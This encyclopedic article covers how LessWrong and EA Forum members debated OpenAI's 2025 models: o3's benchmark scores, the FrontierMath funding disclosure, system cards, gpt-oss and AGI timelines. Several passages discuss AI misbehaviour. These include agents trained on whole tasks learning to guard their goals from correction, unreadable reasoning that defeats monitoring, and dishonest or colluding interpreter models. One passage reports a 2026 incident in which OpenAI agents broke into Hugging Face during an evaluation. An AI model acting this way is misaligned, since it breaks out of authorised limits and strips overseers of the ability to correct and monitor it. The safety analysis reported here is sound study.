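# How LessWrong and the EA Forum reacted to OpenAI in 2025

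## The two forums and the dispute over o3

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum are two discussion sites that host much of the public argument about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on those risks, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, and AI has since become its main subject. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. The sites' memberships overlap, and both have contributors who are safety researchers, some of them employed by AI companies, as well as programmers, philosophers and students. Many contributors use pseudonyms.

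Members vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. Votes from members with high karma can count for more. Karma helps decide what readers see first, but it measures approval and attention rather than accuracy. Authors often crosspost, which means publishing the same text on both sites or copying it over from a newsletter. Many of the long reviews of new models are crossposts from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, which follows AI week by week.

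By the end of 2024 many members distrusted OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with ties to effective altruism, left the board. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team researching how to control superhuman AI, resigned, and Leike wrote that safety had come second to products. The same month reporters found that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a LessWrong regular who had worked there on forecasting and governance, had refused to sign.

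### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. In between, paying users could use it through Deep Research, a product built on it. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Such models are trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives a reward for success, and becomes more likely to reason in the ways that worked. Longer or repeated reasoning uses more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and it attributed o3 to more of the same RL.

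Stein-Perlman (2024), in *o3*, brought the results to both forums the same day.

| Benchmark | Content | Earlier score | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Unpublished mathematics problems | 2% (best earlier model) | 25.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Grid puzzles with a hidden rule | 5% (GPT-4o) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real faults in software projects | 48.9% (o1) | 71.7% |

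ARC-AGI mattered especially in these arguments. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a new rule from a few examples, so memorised knowledge helps little, and the benchmark's designer, François Chollet, had long maintained that language models would not scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yet in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) he called o3's result a genuine breakthrough that brute force alone could not explain. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, still failed some very easy puzzles, and might score under 30% on the harder version he was preparing.

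EA Forum member tobycrisford called this "a huge update", because the best support for his scepticism had been that Chollet's benchmark was unbeaten. He reasoned that either he had been wrong about language models or o3 was a new kind of system, and that AGI looked nearer in both cases. Another member, Hawk.Yang, replied that o3 had added a search procedure to a language model, that planning and permanent memory remained unsolved, and that AGI in the 2030s still seemed right. In reply, tobycrisford said that the 2030s sounded close enough. They disagreed less than their tone suggests, since tobycrisford had previously given real weight to AGI not arriving this century.

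### Brute force or a method that scales

The longer argument took place in the comments on the LessWrong post *o3*. One early commenter argued that using thousands of dollars of compute per puzzle implied brute force on an extreme scale, which works only where a problem is well posed and its solution is easy to verify. The commenter thought FrontierMath and ARC-AGI both fit that description. FrontierMath's answers are mostly numbers or other definite mathematical objects, and programs that simply enumerate candidate rules had already solved about half of ARC-AGI. The commenter granted that the software result was significant, but saw no qualitative change in it.

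A second sceptic compared chess with Go. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by examining 200 million moves a second, but the same approach failed at Go because the possibilities multiply too fast. The sceptic placed ARC-AGI near chess on this scale, and science and business beyond Go. FrontierMath was also easier than its reputation suggested. A quarter of its problems were at the level of olympiads or undergraduate courses, and half were at the level of graduate exams. The mathematician Terence Tao's much-quoted remark about their difficulty concerned only the hardest quarter. Stein-Perlman corrected the original post on this point. Some readers noticed that o3's score of 25% equalled the share of easy problems and suspected it had solved only those, but none of them had the results for individual problems.

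Chollet guessed that o3 had used so much compute by searching through many lines of reasoning, with a second model judging them. Several LessWrong members came to favour a simpler explanation, which was running the model many times and submitting the most common answer. ARC Prize's figures fit that explanation. It tested o3 with 6 samples per puzzle and then with 1,024, and both runs used about 56,000 tokens (word fragments) per sample, so the larger run used more compute by making more attempts of about the same length.

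Majority voting can reliably produce the right answer even when most of a model's samples are wrong. Suppose 20% of a model's samples give the right answer to a problem, 15% give the most common wrong answer, and the rest all give different answers. With 6 samples, there is a 26% chance that none is right, and even when one is, the right answer may appear only once. If ties are broken at random, the vote picks the right answer a little over a third of the time. With 1,024 samples, the right answer gets about 205 votes on average against 154 for the most common wrong one, and it wins more than 99% of the time. If the two percentages were swapped, the larger sample would make failure nearly certain, because voting can only select the answer a model already gives most often. One commenter concluded that on puzzles o3 solved only with 1,024 samples, any single line of reasoning had probably had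 a low chance of being right.

But o3 also reached 75.7% in the cheaper run, far above o1, with only 6 samples. Brute force does not explain that score, so the individual attempts had improved too. Members argued at length over o3's training, in which OpenAI had included 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. The benchmark's rules allowed this, but it made for a poor comparison with models that had no such training. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the puzzles, and nobody could tell how much of the gain came from them.

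The best case for taking o3 seriously rested on how OpenAI had achieved its results, more than on any one score. One commenter argued that quick gains on a fairly varied set of checkable tasks implied a working RL pipeline, to which the company could add more tasks, more compute and better algorithms. The commenter saw no obvious reason for that process to stop at human level. Another commenter replied that the process needs a supply of problems, and that where people must write each one by hand, improvement will probably stop when the problems run out. The first commenter accepted this and narrowed the claim to checkable domains, but added that very superhuman performance in most of those would be "pretty spooky" even if it never spread to other domains.

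At that point the two camps agreed on more than the thread's tone suggested. Both expected RL to keep working on mathematics and code. They disagreed about whether the skill would carry over to work that a program can't grade, which none of the December benchmarks measured. The sceptics relied on informal evidence from users, who found o1 much stronger than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at mathematics but no better at most other things. Their opponents suggested that one model could grade another's essays or business plans, which would give RL a rougher training signal.

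Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, asked in what sense paying more and waiting longer for each answer was a new scaling law. One reply mostly agreed with him, reasoning that inference compute should not grow by as many orders of magnitude as training compute, because a developer pays for inference on every use but can spread the cost of training over all later uses. Others answered that spending on inference can be an investment, because an expensive model can search for good answers on which a cheaper model then trains. The Chinese company DeepSeek had done this when it used its reasoning model R1 in training its V3.

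Running o3 was expensive. One commenter, a mathematician, measured the bars on ARC Prize's cost chart pixel by pixel and estimated that o3 had cost $3,644 per puzzle. If it cost as much per problem on FrontierMath, where its success rate was 25.2%, each correct answer would have cost roughly $14,500, probably more than a suitable expert would charge. Someone replied that the price would fall by orders of magnitude within months, and someone answered that GPT-4's price had not fallen like that.

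Some commenters were dismayed. One had hoped for another decade of normal life, several expected mass unemployment, and another was surprised to read so much about jobs and so little about extinction. The most careful change of mind came from someone who kept ten private logic puzzles to measure progress towards AGI. o1 had solved one, and this person doubted that o3 would do better. Over the following weeks, DeepSeek's model solved two and o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, solved three. Few were solved, but the solutions contained real step-by-step reasoning, and the commenter gave up the belief that language models could never manage it.

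### Who paid for FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it under strict secrecy, and many people assumed that no AI company would see them. On 18 January 2025, a LessWrong member writing as meemi reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. The first public acknowledgement had been a line of thanks in a revised version of the FrontierMath paper, posted on the day OpenAI announced o3. Some contributors had never heard of OpenAI's involvement. meemi also reported, second-hand, that OpenAI had the problems and solutions and used them to validate its models.

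Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied in the thread that the institute had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from revealing the funder until around the o3 launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said there was "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on them. Readers told him to get the agreement in writing, and one offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed problems found even a written promise of limited comfort, questioning how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept it.

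Besiroglu had also mentioned a holdout set, problems kept from OpenAI so that Epoch could verify scores independently. A commenter then quoted Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who had written on Reddit that Epoch was still developing that set and had not yet verified o3's 25% score. Glazer personally believed the score, but the holdout set had not been ready when o3 was tested.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of the agreement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It would receive the questions but not the solutions for 50 of them, which were still being finalised. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. But the agreement did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an unnamed AI company was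 paying, so the contract excuses its public silence but is a poor excuse for not telling the mathematicians. By then the story had reached the technology press, in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

A commenter asked the others to explain the harm, since OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems and a faked score would hardly speed up AI. The member plex answered that hard, reliable tests are scarcer than training data. A company that has one can run it on small models and half-trained versions as often as it likes, and learn which ideas work without training on the problems. People who had hoped the benchmark would warn of danger would then have helped to bring that danger closer. Another member understood this mechanism but still thought FrontierMath did more good than harm, because the public could see from it what was coming.

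Others cared mainly about the concealment. One accepted OpenAI's funding and access but objected that Epoch had obtained work from people who might have refused to do it had they known. The evidence for this complaint was much stronger than for the charge of faster capabilities, because Epoch had admitted the facts. OpenAI had an opportunity to use FrontierMath to speed up its capabilities work, but no one had shown that it did. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3 at all, and meemi conceded that, if this was true, the rumour about validation had been wrong. The denial was plausible for o3 because the problems were only a few months old, but that timing gave no assurance about later models.

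### The released model and the scores since

Epoch published the results of its own test on 18 April 2025, two days after o3's release, and the model scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more compute, better supporting software or a different set of problems, since an early version of the benchmark had 180 problems and the later one had 290. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, treated the gap between Epoch's and OpenAI's results as a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely.

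OpenAI's December chart had already shown two scores for o3, a dark bar at 7% or 8% and a light bar at 25.2%. Mark Chen, a research executive at the company, had said on the livestream that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time settings", and Stein-Perlman had guessed the same day that the dark bar was the fair comparison with the old 2%. Epoch's April result of 10% is close to the dark bar. It hardly suggests that OpenAI invented the 25%, but it is good reason to think that the headline described a way of running o3 that customers would not get.

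ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was also a different model from the December preview, tuned for products and with less compute available. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, well short of the preview's 75.7%. Chollet had warned of a score below 30% on the new ARC-AGI-2, and the released o3 scored under 3% at both settings.

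These limits did not last. Epoch added a harder fourth tier to FrontierMath in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 97.6% on this tier, 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, found Astra's solution close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

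Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. That access can no longer be the main explanation for high scores, because Claude Fable 5.1 reached 87.8% on the same tier and its developer, Anthropic, does not have it. In June 2026 Epoch revised the benchmark to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, so the percentages that members argued over in 2024 and 2025 came from a flawed test. The revised set has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. Epoch has meanwhile moved on to questions that mathematicians have not answered. One collection has 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős that require a computer-checked proof, and Astra solved two of them.

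## Safety disclosure for Deep Research, GPT-4.5 and gpt-oss

Forum writers had argued about what o3's benchmarks showed it could do. Once OpenAI started selling a product that ran on o3, they also asked what the company had tested and how much it should tell the public. Under the version of its Preparedness Framework in force in early 2025, OpenAI tested new models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. An internal Safety Advisory Group rated each risk Low, Medium, High or Critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The company normally published the results in a system card alongside the model.

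### Deep Research

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. The product used an early version of o3 to search the web, read what it found and write a long report with citations. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. The best score ten days earlier had been about 8%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, pointed out that the exam's makers had picked questions that the models of the time got wrong, which makes any model released afterwards look better by comparison. Deep Research could also search the web and run code during the exam.

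OpenAI launched Deep Research without a system card. Mowshowitz (2025), in *We're in Deep Research*, found this hard to reconcile with OpenAI publishing a card for the smaller o3-mini two days earlier. AI companies had promised at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 to report publicly on the safety of significant new models, and he thought the launch went strongly against the spirit of those promises. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, could not tell from the announcement whether anyone had red-teamed the product (deliberately tried to make it misbehave), or whether OpenAI would withdraw it if later testing found a High level of risk.

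OpenAI told Mowshowitz that it had tested this version of o3 under the framework, rated it Medium, and run extra tests on web browsing. It said it would publish a card when it opened the product to the cheaper Plus plan. He learned that OpenAI's general policy was to test before any release, but that it thought it had to publish a card only when a model reached Plus users, free users or outside developers. Mowshowitz replied that the release was not very limited, since anyone with $200 could already use Deep Research. He suspected that OpenAI had hurried the release in response to DeepSeek's R1, and he wondered how it would behave under more pressure and with more at stake.

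OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, confirms the Medium rating and gives it in all four categories. Deep Research was the first OpenAI model rated Medium in cybersecurity. The company also wrote that, according to several of its biology tests, its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That ability would count as High, and OpenAI expected models to reach that level soon.

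The rating supports OpenAI's reply and had reasonable evidence behind it. On ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, Deep Research scored 28%, against a median of 42% for 19 scientists with PhDs. But the warning strengthens Mowshowitz's objection. For three weeks OpenAI had sold a product that, by its own later account, was close to the limit of what its rules allowed it to release, and outsiders had nothing to check. The card also provides a partial answer to Brundage. OpenAI wrote that it had used the time before the wider release for more human probing and automated testing of some risks, so it did part of the safety work after the first customers had access.

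### Rewarding agents for whole tasks

A separate worry on LessWrong was that OpenAI had trained the model with end-to-end RL, which rewards a model for the result of an entire job, such as a research report. The member who opened the main discussion of the launch was dismayed by this. An agent that holds on to its objective and works around interference will probably finish more jobs, so this training might also teach it to guard its goals against people who want to change them.

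Members also worried that the model's reasoning could become unreadable. If training rewards only the result, the model could drift from ordinary English into a private shorthand, or developers could let it think in strings of numbers, which LessWrong members call neuralese. People could then no longer monitor the model by reading its reasoning. One member suggested using a second copy of the model as an interpreter, but doubted that the copy would report honestly on the first.

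Others asked how much of Deep Research's performance came from this training, since most earlier models had taken Humanity's Last Exam without tools. One member offered $250 for a simple program that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet search repeatedly, outline a report and write it section by section, and then found a project that came close. The answer mattered for safety as well as for OpenAI's reputation, because if prompting could match the result, developers could build useful agents without the training that people feared. An early open-source imitation did somewhat worse than Deep Research even when it used o1, but the comparison was inconclusive because Deep Research used o3, a stronger model.

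The system card settled part of this by confirming that OpenAI had used RL on browsing tasks, some with definite answers and some open-ended. A reasoning model graded the results, using a rubric for the open-ended tasks. In December, some of o3's defenders had proposed this kind of reward for work that a program can't grade.

The card's hacking exercises also help separate the model's ability from the effect of its tools. Given twelve attempts at each college-level exercise, Deep Research solved 91% with web browsing and 55% without it. But in many attempts it had found hints or published solutions online. When OpenAI excluded those, the success rate per attempt with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39%, within the margin of error of the rate without browsing. Even without browsing, the model scored nearly three times as high as o1. So browsing helped on these exercises mostly by supplying hints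 and solutions, and the improvement over o1 was in the model itself, though the figures can't show whether it came from o3 or from the training as an agent.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in gave more substance to members' fear that agents would learn to work around obstacles, though it doesn't by itself show that these agents were guarding a goal. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' conduct. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR (2026) reported that it had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and that the company invited it back twice because the first set of data had been too limited. A LessWrong commenter objected that the investigators had relied on AI to analyse the transcripts, and that it was the same model behind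 some of the bad behaviour. The commenter thought this method would fail if the models were really scheming together. Members had raised much the same doubt about using a second copy of a model as an interpreter.

### GPT-4.5 and the word "frontier"

On 27 February OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, which answers without a long chain of thought. This time OpenAI published the system card with the model. The card's first version included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI soon removed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism organisation Giving What We Can, pointed out the claim. Mowshowitz (2025) responded to it in *On GPT-4.5* by noting that OpenAI's staff had described the model on the launch livestream as at the frontier of unsupervised learning.

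The label mattered because some of OpenAI's safety promises covered only frontier models. The White House commitments, for example, applied to models more powerful overall than the existing industry frontier. If a company can decide for itself that its largest model is not a frontier model, it can also decide whether these promises apply to it.

The Verge quoted the rest of the deleted passage, in which OpenAI explained the sentence by saying that GPT-4.5 introduced no new frontier capabilities compared with the company's reasoning models and scored below o1, o3-mini and Deep Research on most Preparedness tests. The ratings are consistent with this. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, where Deep Research was rated Medium. Mowshowitz and the member who started LessWrong's thread *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5* (2025) both accepted that the model brought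 no new dangers, but the member complained that its safety training seemed to consist mostly of teaching it to refuse requests.

So the dispute was over whether "frontier" should refer to measured ability or to scale. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* (2025), called it a frontier model because the public had never been able to test a bigger one. A good argument for counting scale is that developers can train a large model further to reason, and tests of the released version will miss the abilities this brings out. Lambert thought OpenAI might already have used GPT-4.5 to help train its other models.

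Mowshowitz asked OpenAI to affirm that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model and that any future model using more compute than its predecessors would automatically be one too. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model did little direct harm, because the company had tested the model and published the results on the day of release, which is more than it did for Deep Research. He was concerned that OpenAI might apply the same reasoning to its next model.

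### gpt-oss and the worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025). When people use ChatGPT, OpenAI can watch for misuse, ban accounts and quickly add safeguards. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and then copy the model, run it in private and train it to stop refusing requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

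Altman had been moving towards such a release for months. He said in a Reddit question session, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presents the release as a way to stop a few people from controlling AI.

By this time OpenAI had revised the Preparedness Framework, which now tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The main question was whether a model reached the High level. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this on the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could make with the company's best internal RL methods. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for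 computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology tasks with web browsing and another on hacking exercises. They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High capability, and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

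On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above R1 with browsing. It scored below o3 on cybersecurity. Majority voting, which may have produced some of o3's December scores, did not improve its biology results. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. The Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the altered model had not reached High.

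They found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's training and had not done so for o4-mini. This was discouraging for anyone hoping to make open models safe before release.

The study also acknowledged an obvious gap in not fine-tuning the Chinese models or giving them the same tools. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it does not undermine the conclusion about the open models. The comparison with o3 is more doubtful. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but ProtocolQA, one of four. The case that o3 was below High, and gpt-oss with it, therefore depended heavily on that one test. OpenAI was also already treating ChatGPT Agent as High for biology.

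METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it made a holistic judgement, and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, which it did not share. It adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, including better biology training data and a corrected version of ProtocolQA. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and its review did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's text before publication. METR removed one reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request but said its conclusions had not changed.

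### The argument over open weights

LessWrong's announcement thread, *OpenAI releases gpt-oss* (2025), attracted mostly jokes about the name. The serious discussion took place elsewhere, and much of it praised OpenAI's fine-tuning study. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, called fine-tuning a mandatory part of testing any open model and contrasted OpenAI with Meta and DeepSeek, which had shown no sign of doing it. He quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who commended the company for listing which outside recommendations it had adopted and which it had not. Adler also recalled that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous testing for all its frontier models, had not done it, and had later quietly dropped the promise.

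Mowshowitz roughly agreed with OpenAI's rule against releasing a model that reaches High or makes open models substantially more dangerous. But he had doubts about the second condition, because each new model could be slightly more dangerous than the best one already available and then become the standard for the next. The total danger could rise a long way without anyone breaking the rule.

Mowshowitz still called the release a "huge mistake", mainly because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. gpt-oss shows its full reasoning, so he expected Chinese companies to learn OpenAI's methods from it and narrow the gap. A commenter on his review disputed this in detail, having found gpt-oss lacking in knowledge, unreliable and prone to gibberish when the input format changed slightly. Qwen already had an open model that matched gpt-oss on its best benchmarks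 without those defects. It also had its own methods for producing training data, so it had little reason to train on gpt-oss's output. The commenter had better evidence about distillation, having used the models, whereas Mowshowitz relied partly on AI-written forecasts in which the commenter found several plain errors.

In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tentatively supported the release, though he estimated that it would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism. He put the chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight count as High at about 25%, and did not believe OpenAI's tests ruled this out. He thought the tests were good evidence that the model was not much more dangerous than other open models, but he considered the absolute level of risk more relevant, because otherwise each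 company can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

Commenters suggested that he might be overestimating the danger. One thought the model was too weak and too likely to make things up to pose much risk. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, said that biology benchmarks miss much of the manual skill the work requires. This commenter was waiting for experiments in which novices attempt real laboratory tasks with an AI's help. The objection to benchmarks applies to all the biology scores in this dispute, including the reassuring ones.

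Greenblatt had set out his general reasoning on the EA Forum in June, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025). He guessed that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. COVID-19 killed around 30 million, and he thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total also depends on how far the increase exceeds 0.1% and on the possibility of something worse than COVID.

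He weighed this against the danger of AI systems taking control from humans, which he put at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain a model and study its internals, and let the public see what AI can do. He expected AI takeover and related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, openness would need to reduce the toll by only about one part in 16,000 to offset the deaths it caused in a year.

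It is hard to know whether openness reduces that toll at all. Greenblatt conceded that open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thought was probably bad. He did not try to fully justify his view that the net effect is beneficial. He therefore declined to campaign for such releases, and advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against them either, but to press companies to be honest about risks and keep their existing promises. He expected to oppose open weights once models could speed up AI research by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help.

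The strongest open models were Chinese when gpt-oss came out, and they still are. At launch the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Willison (2025) quoted, ranked gpt-oss-120b first among American open models but behind DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen3. By late 2026 the best open models were only some months behind the best closed ones. Mowshowitz feared such a small gap, but it is weak evidence that gpt-oss helped narrow it, because the leading Chinese developers already had better models.

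Closed models have become more dangerous by OpenAI's own measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. Safeguards like account bans and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model. If an open model reaches the same level, OpenAI could truthfully argue that releasing another would add little risk, and the fixed limit at High would be the only remaining objection to the release.

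## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and forecasts of AI progress

OpenAI had said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, and many LessWrong members doubted that it was much of an improvement. Earlier generations of GPT had improved mainly through more pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI reportedly used about ten times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4. If the extra compute had improved the model only slightly, AGI was probably further away. Members spent much of 2025 revising their "timelines", or forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

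### Was GPT-4.5 a real improvement?

GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, but it did worse than the reasoning models at software tasks. Altman had warned that benchmarks would not reflect its strengths, and its admirers praised its taste. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted five pairs of unlabelled answers, each with one from GPT-4.5 and one from an older model, and voters preferred the older model's answer in four of them.

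One LessWrong commenter thought the talk of taste was an accidental admission of defeat. When GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, people quickly found things that the new model could do and the old one couldn't, though with GPT-4 these were mostly tricky puzzles and obscure facts. The commenter found the answers in each of Karpathy's pairs very similar, and usually bad in the same way. The model still had room to improve. When the commenter asked it about LessWrong trivia, it called Yudkowsky, who is American, an Israeli blogger.

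Another member replied that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with the wrong model. OpenAI had long since replaced the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and this member guessed that GPT-4o might already use four or five times as much compute as the original. GPT-4.5 would then use only three or four times as much as GPT-4o, too small a step to produce obvious examples of improvement. The improvement over the original GPT-4 would be plain. Companies now release so many intermediate models that a large advance can happen without any single step looking large.

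Someone else disagreed, saying that a big jump from the original GPT-4 would still stand out to people who remembered it, and this one didn't. The reply explains why GPT-4.5 felt like a small step, but it depends on guesses about compute figures that OpenAI has never published. Testing GPT-4.5 against the original wouldn't settle the matter either, because OpenAI had also spent two years improving post-training.

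OpenAI shelved GPT-4.5 within months and never released a reasoning version, which Ord later argued on the EA Forum was telling. He thought that if such a version would have been too slow or expensive, that was itself a drawback of larger models. A forum member answered that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, and that OpenAI might simply have found RL a better use of its next dollar.

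### GPT-5 and the predictions made before it

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Until then, ChatGPT's users had to choose between GPT-4o, o3 and several other confusingly named models. GPT-5 merged a fast model and a reasoning model behind a router, a program that decides which one answers each question. The initial reception was poor. The router broke down for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Some bars in OpenAI's launch charts didn't match their numbers. The company also removed GPT-4o without warning and restored it for paying users after they protested. Many people had expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Altman had encouraged them by posting a picture of the Death Star the night before the launch.

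Forum members were waiting instead for GPT-5's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures task difficulty by human time, and GPT-5 usually works several times faster than a person. Its reliability also varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

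In July, Greenblatt had predicted that GPT-5 would have a time horizon of 2.75 hours. He started from o3's horizon of an hour and a half and applied the recent four-month doubling time to the four months between the two releases. This gave three hours, which he lowered slightly because of early reports about GPT-5. He would have taken a result above six hours as a sign of very fast progress. His prediction was about half an hour too high, and a commenter noted that excluding spurious failures raises METR's figure to 2 hours 41 minutes.

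Another member expected GPT-5 to score in the low 80s on SWE-bench Verified, and said that even 80% would put AI well behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI largely automates AI research during 2027. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% for mid-2025. GPT-5 scored 74.9%.

### Greenblatt's longer timelines

Later in August Greenblatt explained how the year had changed his mind. He had thought that companies might greatly scale up RL and also get some very large training runs to work, and that models could then have reached eight-hour horizons by August, but they had reached about two hours. Progress was still faster than before. By his count the horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. But the data also fitted a single jump with o3, followed by a return to near the old rate.

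He expected the 50% horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two working weeks around the start of 2028. He cared more about when models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, because he thought AI might then start to speed up AI research substantially. GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was only about 25 minutes. A working month is roughly 400 times as long, which is between eight and nine doublings, or about four years at 170 days each. He guessed that full automation of research engineering would take about two more years after that.

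He therefore lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%, partly because a steady trend made it less likely that progress would soon level off. His largest disagreement with Kokotajlo was about whether doublings would get easier. Somebody who can manage a project lasting several months may need few new skills to manage one lasting several years, so horizons could at some point grow faster than exponentially. Greenblatt thought there was a 10% or 15% chance that this effect would halve the average doubling time before models could reliably do month-long tasks. He thought Kokotajlo would say about 35%.

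Several commenters were uneasy that so many forecasts depended on a single data set from METR. Another thought that software engineering might be surprisingly easy to automate, since companies could mass-produce training tasks from public code. A member countered that RL gets slower as tasks get longer, and that a model learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months for a single attempt.

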